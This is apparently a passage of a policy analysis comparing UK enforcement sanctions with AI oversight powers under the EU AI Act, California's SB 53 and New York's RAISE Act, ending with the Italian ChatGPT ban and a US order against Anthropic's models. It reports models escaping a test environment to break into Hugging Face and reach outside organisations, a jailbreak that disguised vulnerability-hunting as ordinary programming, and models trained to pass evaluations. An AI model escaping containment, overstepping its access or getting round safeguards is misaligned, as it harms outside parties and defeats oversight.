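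Even so, the risk of having to pay compensation could make a regulator hesitate. A week's halt to a popular AI product might cost its provider more than a small agency spends in a year, and the agency would have to act before it had all the evidence. The unreasonableness test is a sensible compromise because it protects an inspector who acted on good grounds and still gives a firm some compensation when the regulator was careless. If regulators had to compensate firms for every notice that a tribunal later cancelled, they would probably issue very few.

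### What a variable penalty costs

The Environment Agency calculates variable penalties almost the way a judge would, using the Sentencing Council's guideline for environmental offences. It sets a starting point based on how blameworthy the firm was, how much harm it did and how large its turnover is, then adjusts that figure.

Suppose a large company deliberately dumps waste and causes the most serious category of harm. The starting point for its penalty is £1 million, the highest on the scale, within a range of £450,000 to £3 million. The other amounts below are invented, because the Agency sets them by judgement.

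| Step | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | £1,000,000 |
| Poor compliance record | +£300,000 | £1,300,000 |
| Money saved by dumping | +£250,000 | £1,550,000 |
| Compensation already paid to neighbours | −£50,000 | £1,500,000 |
| Early admission and prompt help | −£300,000 | £1,200,000 |

The Agency then checks that the total is proportionate and that the firm can pay, and has to explain its reasoning. It adds the financial gain only where it can establish the amount with some certainty. For an AI firm, the cost of a skipped safety test would be fairly easy to estimate, but the profit from releasing a product three months early would not. The *Extending civil sanction variable monetary penalty powers response document* describes 62 responses, the largest number of which supported using the sentencing guideline, mainly because it was clear.

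Until December 2023 the law capped these penalties at £250,000, and the Agency divided every starting point by four to fit the cap. The same company would have paid at most £250,000, exactly what it had saved, and a variable penalty could not have cancelled a larger gain. There is no upper limit for offences committed from 11 December 2023, as Macrory had recommended seventeen years earlier. The Agency still applies the old reduction to earlier offences.

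Undertakings became popular, while the Agency imposed few variable penalties in the years of the cap. Firms liked undertakings for much the same reasons as the Australian firms that gave them. The Agency normally accepts an offer only if it goes beyond what the firm must do anyway, puts the damage right and covers the Agency's costs. The offer often includes a payment to an environmental charity. The Agency will not normally accept one for a deliberate offence, or once it has proposed a variable penalty, so a firm has good reason to come forward early.

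Fixed penalties had a different problem. They are £300 for a company and £100 for an individual, according to the Environment Agency's *Annex 1* (2026), a consultation draft, but the Agency must still prove the offence to the criminal standard to impose one. It concedes in its *Consultation on changes to the enforcement and sanctions policy* (2026) that fixed penalties aren't generally worth the cost for frequent minor offences.

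### Easier penalties for water companies

After years of public anger about sewage in rivers, the government lowered the standard of proof for some penalties, but only for water companies. Under the Water (Special Measures) Act 2025, the Environment Agency will be able to fine them up to £500,000 on the balance of probabilities. It will keep its unlimited penalties for serious offences that it can prove beyond reasonable doubt. Fixed penalties will depend on turnover, ranging from £400 for the smallest companies to £20,000 for those with a turnover of £250 million or more.

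The Agency will have to impose a fixed penalty in some cases, such as when a company fails to report a serious pollution incident within four hours or when the monitor on a storm overflow works for less than 90% of the year. It can choose not to if it plans stronger action or if the circumstances were exceptional.

According to Defra's *New penalties for water company offences*, the environment ministry received 12,159 responses to its proposals and decided to go ahead. All but 180 of those responses came through two organised campaigns, so support was less broad than the total suggests. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that some water companies objected. In August 2026 the Agency was still consulting on how it would use the powers. It is also getting penalties on the lower standard for other industries, including a £1,000 fixed penalty for breaches of new rules on tracking waste electronically.

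For a company with a turnover of £250 million, £20,000 is at most 0.008% of the year's income, too little to worry its finance director. The penalties are better designed than their size suggests, though, because several of them punish a missing report or a broken monitor. Those failures are easy to prove and would otherwise help the company hide worse ones. In Becker's terms, the Agency has accepted less severe penalties in return for near certainty of punishment, and the American evidence on inspections slightly favours that choice.

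### Why HSE stayed out

Parliament listed HSE among the regulators that could receive powers under the 2008 Act, but HSE has never taken them up. The most likely reason is that it had little use for half of them. It already had improvement and prohibition notices, which are faster to serve than the Act's versions and need less proof. The Act could have added only undertakings and the power to fine.

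The case for civil fines also got weaker. Parliament raised the maximum penalties for most safety offences in magistrates' courts at about the same time, and from 2016 a sentencing guideline tied safety fines to turnover. HSE's average fine rose from £12,642 in 2004/05 to about £150,000 now, roughly a twelvefold increase before adjusting for inflation. Macrory's complaint that courts fine too little no longer fits workplace safety very well. Since 2012, Fee for Intervention has also let HSE charge a firm a fee for a breach without proving it in court.

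Macrory complained that a regulator may leave a breach unpunished when prosecution is the only way to punish it, and his complaint still applies. HSE prosecutes so rarely that most firms in breach pay for the inspector's time but face no penalty. A moderate civil fine would fill the obvious gap between that bill and prosecution for firms that keep getting notices, such as the napkin manufacturer with four earlier enforcement actions.

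### Judge in its own cause?

The most obvious objection to civil sanctions is that one body investigates the firm, decides that it is guilty and sets the penalty. To separate these roles, Macrory recommended that senior officials away from the field decide on variable penalties, that the money go to the Treasury, and that an independent tribunal hear appeals. The 2008 Act also requires proof to the criminal standard and lets ministers suspend a regulator's powers if it repeatedly ignores its own published guidance.

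Those safeguards work best for firms that can afford a lawyer. Macrory acknowledged that small businesses might lack the money to challenge a penalty, but thought the benefits outweighed this concern. That judgment was easier to accept when regulators had to meet the criminal standard of proof. Under the new, lower standard, a small waste firm that receives a mistaken £1,000 penalty may well find it cheaper to pay than to appeal. A water company or a large AI provider would not have that problem.

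The Confederation of British Industry told Macrory that inspectors might adopt a "parking ticket" mentality and that firms would stop talking to them openly. The British Retail Consortium expected fines for slips that had until then led to advice, and argued that rogue traders feared court more than a regulator's penalty. Macrory replied that a regulator's penalty could take away the profit from a breach, which courts often failed to do. He was right about the courts, but for thirteen years the £250,000 cap meant that the new penalties could also fail to remove the profit in large cases.

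Others feared that firms would pay to avoid conviction. Macrory wanted to reserve prosecution for deliberate, reckless or repeated breaches and for some with grave consequences. The Office of Fair Trading (OFT), then the consumer regulator, objected to any system that allowed prosecution only after civil measures had failed. It preferred to prosecute at once where the harm was serious and nothing else seemed likely to work. Both positions allow a regulator to skip the lower levels of the pyramid in a bad case.

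The worry that firms can buy their way out of prosecution has some recent support. The Environment Agency now wants to accept undertakings more flexibly, and cites the court backlog as one reason. An offer that repairs a river in six months may well be better for everyone than a trial in three years. But if court delays determine which firms avoid a conviction, the choice of sanction no longer depends on what the firm did.

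*Reforming the water sector* (2026), by Parliament's Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee, argues that repeated and serious failures should have serious consequences, but that these need not be ever larger fines. It recommends that the regulator impose turnaround plans faster, backed by a real threat of special administration, in which court-appointed managers run the company. This gives the regulator a sanction at the top of the pyramid that it can use without cutting customers off from an essential service.

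### Does any of it work?

Macrory asked regulators how their enforcement affected compliance, and most could tell him only how many notices they had issued and how many prosecutions they had brought. The best figures came from Companies House, the registrar that collects British companies' annual accounts. In 1991, 86% of companies filed on time. Companies House introduced automatic penalties for late filing in June 1992, and the rate rose immediately to 92% and later to about 96%. Late filing fell by more than 40% at first and by about 70% overall.

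There was no comparison group, but a jump that large and sudden is hard to explain any other way. The result is still narrow, because the registrar knows exactly which accounts are late, so the chance of detection is close to 100%, and filing on time takes little effort. It is good evidence of how a penalty might work on an AI provider that misses a deadline for reporting an incident, but almost no evidence of how one might work on a provider whose model is unsafe in a way that nobody has noticed.

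These penalties also predate the 2008 Act by sixteen years. Macrory supported the Act's own tools with arguments, foreign examples and the backing of most of the people he consulted, but he had no evidence comparable to the American inspection lotteries. The Act requires ministers to review each set of powers after three years and ask whether it has met its objectives. If a review only compared firms after different sanctions, the selection effect would again distort the results.

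### Hodges and the case for learning

Christopher Hodges, a legal scholar at Oxford, would say that Macrory improved the wrong part of the system. In *Law and Corporate Behaviour* (2015) and later work, he argues that regulators rely too much on deterrence, though he finds little evidence that it works, and that most breaches come from mistakes, pressure at work or badly designed systems. Preventing another breach depends on finding out what happened, which is harder when people keep quiet because they expect punishment.

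Hodges's favourite example is civil aviation. Pilots and engineers report their own errors and near misses, and airlines and regulators analyse the reports and share the lessons. Staff can expect fair treatment unless they were grossly negligent or acted deliberately. Flying became very safe under this system. Hodges wants other regulators to take a similar approach, supporting firms that can show they are committed to behaving well and reserving tough sanctions for those that intend to do wrong.

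Some of the workplace evidence supports his argument. Prosecuted businesses in New South Wales said court cases could push firms to hide breaches, and staff told friendly inspectors things they kept from stern ones. The argument seems especially strong for AI, where the provider often learns about a fault long before any regulator could.

Aviation is an unusually favourable case, though. Crashes are public, pilots share the danger with their passengers, and a regulator that can ground an airline backs up the open reporting. An AI firm can hide a near miss much more easily, and its staff are rarely the ones hurt. The American studies, for all their flaws, also tend to find that inspections with penalties do more than inspections without them, and fines for water pollution led to improvements at other plants that inspectors had not visited. Hodges's system also needs the regulator to tell an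 honest firm from one that only seems honest, which is the hardest judgement in Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid too.

The two approaches fit together better if the regulator punishes failure to report more heavily than the error itself. Under the new water rules, a company that fails to report a serious spill within four hours gets an automatic penalty, separate from any penalty for the spill. A firm that reported promptly could get a lighter sanction, or only an order to fix the fault, as the Environment Agency's discount for early admissions already allows. The size of the discount is a matter of judgement. If it is too small, firms will keep quiet and hope to avoid detection, and if it is too generous, they can plan a breach and then confess to reduce the penalty.

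## Powers over frontier models in the European Union, California and New York

The European Union's (EU) AI Act gives one regulator, the European Commission, most of the tools that Macrory wanted for Britain. The Commission can use them on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms build into their own products. The Commission's AI Office does the daily work. Providers have had legal duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

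Every provider must document its model, explain its abilities and limits to the firms that build on it, have a policy for following copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's nearest equivalent to frontier models, must also test them, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to the European Commission, most providers of such models have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to meet these duties.

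### What the Commission can do

| Power | When the Commission can use it | Earlier step the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | To check compliance | None |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | To check compliance | An information request that produced too little |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | To investigate a systemic risk | None |
| Order to comply (Article 93) | The provider neglects its general duties, such as documentation | None |
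| Order to reduce a risk (Article 93) | Serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk | An evaluation |
| Order to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93) | Where "necessary and appropriate" | None |
| Interim measures (July 2026 rules) | Urgent risk of serious damage, and an apparent breach | None |
| Fine (Article 101) | Deliberate or negligent breach, or failure to co-operate | Preliminary findings and a chance to reply |

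Article 91, as published by the European Commission, requires an information request to state its purpose, the information wanted, the deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of member states' representatives. When investigating a systemic risk, the office doesn't have to request information first. An alert from its panel of independent scientists is one likely reason to start an evaluation.

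The procedural rules the Commission adopted in July, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let evaluators ask for whatever the provider's own employees can see, including the source code, the servers and the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Evaluators can also make the provider switch off logs that would show what they are testing. This is a sensible precaution, because a provider that could read the evaluators' questions could train its model to pass them, much as the Canadian workers staged compliance for an inspector.

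The Commission can appoint outside experts to run an evaluation, but it has to consider whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them have probably worked for a company that makes one, so this could leave the Commission with few candidates.

Under Article 93, the Commission "may request" measures, but it can fine a provider that refuses, so in practice these requests are orders. The Commission can order a provider to meet its general duties under Articles 53 and 54, but Article 93 oddly omits Article 55, which contains the duties to test frontier models and reduce their risks. The Commission therefore needs an evaluation that has raised serious concern before it can order a safety repair, although it can order the provider to withdraw the model without any evaluation.

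On paper, the Commission can take a frontier model off the market more easily than it can order a repair, which is the reverse of an enforcement pyramid. This probably matters less in practice, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate and a court would ask whether a milder order would have been enough.

Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also takes back what customers already have. The two are nearly the same when a model runs on its provider's servers. They are very different for an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, because its developer can stop offering the files but can't delete other people's copies.

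A provider can also avoid an order by making commitments. Before it orders anything, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a frontier model offers during the dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. This is close to a British undertaking. The Commission can reopen the case if the provider breaks its commitment, and has to take such commitments into account if it later sets a fine.

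Article 94 also gives providers procedural rights borrowed from EU product safety law, according to the Act's recitals (reproduced by Springlex, 2024). The regulator must explain its orders and normally allow the provider at least ten working days to reply. In an emergency it can act first, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible and review the order promptly.

### Acting in an emergency

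The July rules also let the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act covers, and it has found an apparent breach of the Act.

That makes the power closer to a British stop notice than to HSE's prohibition notice, which HSE can issue without a breach. But it lacks some of the stop notice's protections. The July rules set no time limit for interim measures and have no equivalent of the British completion certificate, so a provider could do everything it thought the Commission wanted and still not know when it could return.

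The power may also be open to challenge. The Commission wrote these rules under two provisions of the Act, one about how to run evaluations and one about fine proceedings. A provider that had to stop selling its model could argue that the EU's legislators never gave the Commission this power.

### Fines

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to firms with turnover below €500 million. A firm with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

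The Commission has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It can fine a provider for breaking the Act's rules, ignoring an information request or giving a misleading answer, refusing access to a model, or disobeying an order. A firm could therefore get a large fine for obstructing the AI Office even if nobody found anything wrong with its model. Like the new English water penalties, these fines reduce the benefit of hiding evidence.

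Before fining a provider, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the end of the breach to impose a fine. Each information request or other formal step restarts the five-year period, up to ten years in total.

Article 101 requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. It doesn't mention the firm's gain from the breach, which Macrory wanted every penalty to remove. The Commission could still count the gain as part of the breach's gravity, and a fine within the 3% cap could remove it in most cases. The cap might be too low if a provider released a very profitable model months early by skipping its tests.

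### Starting low by choice

The law seldom requires the Commission to use its powers in a set order, but the Commission has chosen to start by holding informal compliance talks with providers. It calls these its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks fail. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September 2026 that it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

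This looks a lot like Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, with the option of starting higher when the danger is great. Baldwin and Black would probably ask whether the AI Office has the capacity to carry out the threats at the top of the pyramid.

### Finished products, and the dates that moved

Separate rules cover AI systems, the finished products that people use. Under Article 79, a national authority that finds a system both risky and in breach of the Act can order the operator to repair, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. If the operator doesn't act, the authority can ban the system. Article 82 also covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous, so here the Act does have something like HSE's power to act without a breach.

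Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* describes three tiers of fines for AI systems under Article 99. The maximum fine is 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million for banned uses of AI, 3% or €15 million for most other breaches, and 1% or €7.5 million for false information. The higher figure applies to large firms and the lower one to small firms.

An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delayed much of this just before it was due to start. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the main duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, education and law enforcement, now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices begin on 2 August 2028. The powers over general-purpose models kept their original date. The law also banned AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, effective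 2 December 2026.

The same law put the AI Office in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot from the firm that trained the model behind it. For these systems, the AI Office has stronger tools than it has for the models themselves:

- It can enter the firm's business premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff.
- It can charge the firm the full cost of investigating a breach, much as HSE does under Fee for Intervention.
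- It can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the firm obeys. For a firm with a turnover of €20 billion, that is about €2.7 million a day.
- It must publish its decisions and name the firm.

Article 101 has no such publication rule for fines on model providers, and it does not clearly allow daily penalties against them. The difference is hard to justify, because the American evidence suggests that naming firms can improve the behaviour of others, and a daily penalty is the obvious way to deal with a provider that ignores an order.

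Under this scheme, if one company had built both the wholesaler's payment agent and the model, the AI Office would supervise that company and a national authority would supervise the wholesaler. The national authority might have little legal basis to act. Paying invoices is probably not a high-risk use, and Article 79 covers risks to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, which don't easily include money sent to the wrong account. The European Commission also describes its thinking on AI agents as preliminary.

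By March 2026, only eight of the EU's 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025, according to Gao (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### The first requests for information

The Commission first used its new powers on Monday 24 August 2026, three weeks after it got them. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives this date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026) gives 1 September in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, and Forkast gives 29 August, but both dates are too late, because two news services had already covered the requests for information on 26 August.

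In one of those early reports, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, Borak (2026) counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. The other, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, is based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge. It shows that more than 30 firms got questions about copyright, and that only some developers of the most advanced models got a separate set about safety. Virkkunen didn't name those developers.

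The safety questions covered how firms protect their models and buildings so that no person or AI can steal a model. The Commission also asked how much access firms give outside testers, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor the use of a model after release.

Virkkunen said the Commission hadn't written to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some. It sent the copyright questions to firms that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal requests. So the Commission escalated against firms that had ignored it, which is tit for tat in practice. Nielsen and Parker found little tit for tat when they surveyed Australian businesses.

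The letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, a firm that doesn't reply gets a second request, and faces a fine if it ignores that one too. Article 101 doesn't require a second request, so this seems to be the Commission's choice, and it lets firms delay once without being fined.

The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints from the public, for whistleblowers and for firms that build on other companies' models. These could matter more than the letters, because an AI regulator will often learn about a fault only if somebody inside the company reports it, whereas a safety inspector can see an unguarded saw by visiting the factory.

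Few staff are available to read the answers. The European Commission says the whole AI Office has more than 125 people. Before the powers took effect, Virkkunen said that 40 of about 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That is the closest available figure for the evaluation staff, though some of the 40 presumably do other work. The Office advertised about 40 more posts, including technical and legal ones, with a deadline of 8 September.

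That may still be too few. The think tank Pour Demain judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, in a report cited by Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The 2026 amending law promises "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

The AI Office has only a few dozen firms to watch, while American safety inspectors have 8 million workplaces. It could plausibly inspect every frontier provider each year, but its chance of finding a hidden fault would still depend on how good its evaluators were.

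### California and New York

American states rely mostly on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they handle catastrophic risks. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

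The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. The Act protects employees who report dangers and forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The legislature passed those changes in 2026, which brought the law much closer to California's.

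| | EU, general-purpose models | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who enforces | The Commission | The attorney general, in court | The attorney general, in court, with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |
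| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Power to stop a model | Yes | No | No |

Lawmakers in both states had considered a power to stop models. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and let the attorney general ask a court to intervene, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later changes removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original amount.

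California's attorney general might still be able to seek an injunction under the state's older law on unfair business practices, which can cover breaches of other statutes. But that would require persuading a judge, which would be slower than an inspector writing a notice on the spot.

The penalties are small for the firms concerned. A $1 million penalty is 0.005% of an annual revenue of $20 billion, the same share that a £20,000 automatic penalty takes from an English water company with a turnover of £400 million. The attorney general can count several violations in one case, but would need hundreds to match the largest fine the EU could impose for one.

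SB 53 also lets firms write much of their own standard. The attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer breaks its published framework. A precise promise, such as running a named test before every release, is much easier to enforce than a vague promise to use appropriate safeguards, so a cautious lawyer would advise the firm to be vague. HSE's inspectors avoid this problem because they measure a firm against standards that it didn't write.

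Publicity will probably have little effect either. From 2027 California's emergency office has to report each year on the incidents that developers disclose, but only in anonymous and combined form, whereas OSHA's press releases named the employer.

### Washington

On 24 September 2026, US senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a federal regime with larger penalties. According to Mills, their Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

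A breach that lasted five days could then cost more than SB 53's maximum for a single violation, and one that lasted a year could cost about $91 million. Daily penalties work well against a firm that leaves a known fault in place, because each day of delay increases the total. They work badly for a sudden accident, because a single violation would cost at most $250,000 if a model did all its damage in one afternoon.

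President Trump tried to weaken state AI laws with an executive order in December 2025. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and tied some federal funding to states' policies. The order did not cancel SB 53 or RAISE, because only Congress or a court can override a state statute. In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI rules.

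The federal government can also act against a model without any new AI law, as it did in its June 2026 order against Anthropic.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and, on their own, broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A recent Anthropic model had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews reporting.

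Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The strongest argument against coverage is that Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But the exclusion doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, and OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's real servers, even if OpenAI never meant them to. Article 55 also requires providers of frontier models to reduce systemic risks that come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. That wording would make little sense if the Act covered nothing that happened before release. The case for coverage seems somewhat better, though a court could reasonably disagree.

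The break-in also happened before the Commission could fine anyone, so OpenAI could object to a penalty for something it did before Article 101 applied. The Commission would have a stronger case if it pursued weaknesses in OpenAI's testing that continued after 2 August.

Even if the Act applies, its most severe sanctions are poorly suited to risks from a company's own tests. Withdrawing an unreleased model from the market changes nothing, and withdrawing a released one stops customers from using it but doesn't stop the tests. An order to reduce the risk, for example by isolating test machines from the internet, would be useful, but Article 93 currently requires an evaluation first.

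SB 53 would cover even less of it. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death or injury, or harm on a catastrophic scale, and nobody has reported either here. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, but the attorney general would have to prove that the deception occurred, that it happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and that it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. It would be easier to argue that OpenAI had broken its own published framework, which must cover the danger of a model escaping oversight during internal use. The penalty in a successful case would be up to $1 million per violation.

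The RAISE Act was not yet in force. The version New York's legislature first passed would have fit better, because it treated a model acting without any user's request as a reportable incident if that showed an increased risk of critical harm. The final version uses definitions much like California's.

European authorities responded faster than the legal doubts might suggest, but their measures were mild. Gao reported that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. Both accounts could be true if the notice came after the post.

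The Commission then asked for documents. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied some voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, Euronews reported on 14 October. In September the Commission had confirmed it was in contact with the two companies but would not say whether they were among the 30 or more recipients, according to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*.

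An HSE inspector who found a dangerous test under way could prohibit it at any stage of the product's development. None of these AI laws clearly gives a regulator that power. The EU's interim measures come closest, because keeping a model off the market is only one example of what the Commission can order. The Commission would still need to find an apparent breach, and lawyers dispute whether OpenAI's test could breach the Act at all.

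## Two orders that took AI models offline: ChatGPT in Italy and Claude in the United States

Two governments have forced leading AI models offline using laws that weren't written for AI. Italy used privacy law against OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2023, and the United States used export law against two of Anthropic's Claude models in 2026.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It relied on Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which lets a regulator limit or ban a firm's use of personal data. The Garante's president issued the order alone under an urgent procedure, and it took effect immediately. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done to comply, or it could face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover.

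A chatbot can hardly answer Italian users without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked visitors from Italy.

The Garante published its reasons. OpenAI hadn't properly told people that it was collecting their data, and the Garante saw no legal basis for gathering personal data in bulk to train a model. ChatGPT sometimes got facts about real people wrong, and nothing stopped children under 13 from using it, although OpenAI's terms excluded them. Ten days before the order, a bug had shown some users other people's chat titles and payment details.

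Most of these were failures to meet ordinary duties, with no sign of imminent serious harm. A British safety inspector facing comparable failures would probably have set a deadline and let the work continue, whereas the Garante stopped the service first and set the deadline afterwards.

On 11 April, after talks with OpenAI, the Garante published conditions for the company to meet by 30 April. OpenAI had to explain its use of data to users and non-users, choose a valid legal basis for training, let people object to the use of their data, and give them a way to have false statements about themselves corrected or deleted. It also had to ask users their age. The Garante gave OpenAI until the end of September to build a proper age verification system, so the ban could end before that system was ready.

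ChatGPT returned on 28 April. OpenAI had published a fuller privacy notice, added a form for opting out of training and begun asking users their age before letting them in. It told the Garante that it could not yet correct the model's mistakes about people, and offered to delete the information instead. The Garante's list had allowed for this. If the Garante had insisted on a chatbot that never makes false statements about anyone, the ban might have lasted for years.

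### What the ban did, and the fine

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the ban as a natural experiment, comparing the activity of programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. In an early version of the study, covering about 8,000 users, output in Italy fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for tools to bypass internet blocks increased.

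A later version, with more than 36,000 users, found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones got slower at routine tasks. The results changed between versions, which is a reason not to rely much on either. The quick recovery and the interest in workarounds suggest that a national block on a website inconveniences people more than it prevents them from using it.

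Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that shares in Italian companies with more to gain from generative AI did about 9% worse during the ban than shares in companies with less to gain. This is weak evidence, though, because it covers only four weeks in one country and other news could have moved the prices.

The Garante announced the outcome of its investigation in December 2024. It fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. It found that OpenAI had a weak legal basis for training, was not transparent enough, lacked age checks and had failed to notify it of the March 2023 data breach. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times the company's revenue in Italy in the period concerned. It appealed, and in March 2025 a court in Rome suspended the fine while it considered the case.

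The order led OpenAI to change ChatGPT within a month. The fine came 20 months after those changes, for faults that OpenAI had largely dealt with, so any value the fine had was as a warning to other firms.

### Three days of Claude Fable 5

The American order was faster and covered far more people. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted organisations in a programme called Glasswing, which mostly used it to find weaknesses in their own software. A source close to the company told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that Anthropic had notified the government several times and that nobody objected.

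Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, reported a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. They got Fable to identify software weaknesses it was supposed to avoid by wording a request as ordinary programming work. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary.

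The two sides disagree about what happened the next day. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and wouldn't explain the threat.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, in any country. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

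### The case for the order

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, set out the government's case on X the next day. As Tom's Hardware reported in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. According to Sacks, the jailbreak broke the barrier between a consumer product and a model with the abilities of a cyberweapon, a kind of model that Anthropic itself had called dangerous. He said the government acted reluctantly and would lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the fault.

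If that is accurate, the government followed a kind of enforcement pyramid, asking first and giving an order only after a refusal. But it went from a phone call to a worldwide shutdown in an afternoon.

Officials also had older worries. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic cut off a telecoms company soon after the government asked. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

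This may be why the order covered Mythos as well as Fable. Including Mythos otherwise makes little sense, because the Amazon report concerned Fable's safeguards, which the vetted users of Mythos didn't need to get round. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *The Once and Future Fable 3* and argues that cutting off Mythos mainly hurt the defenders.

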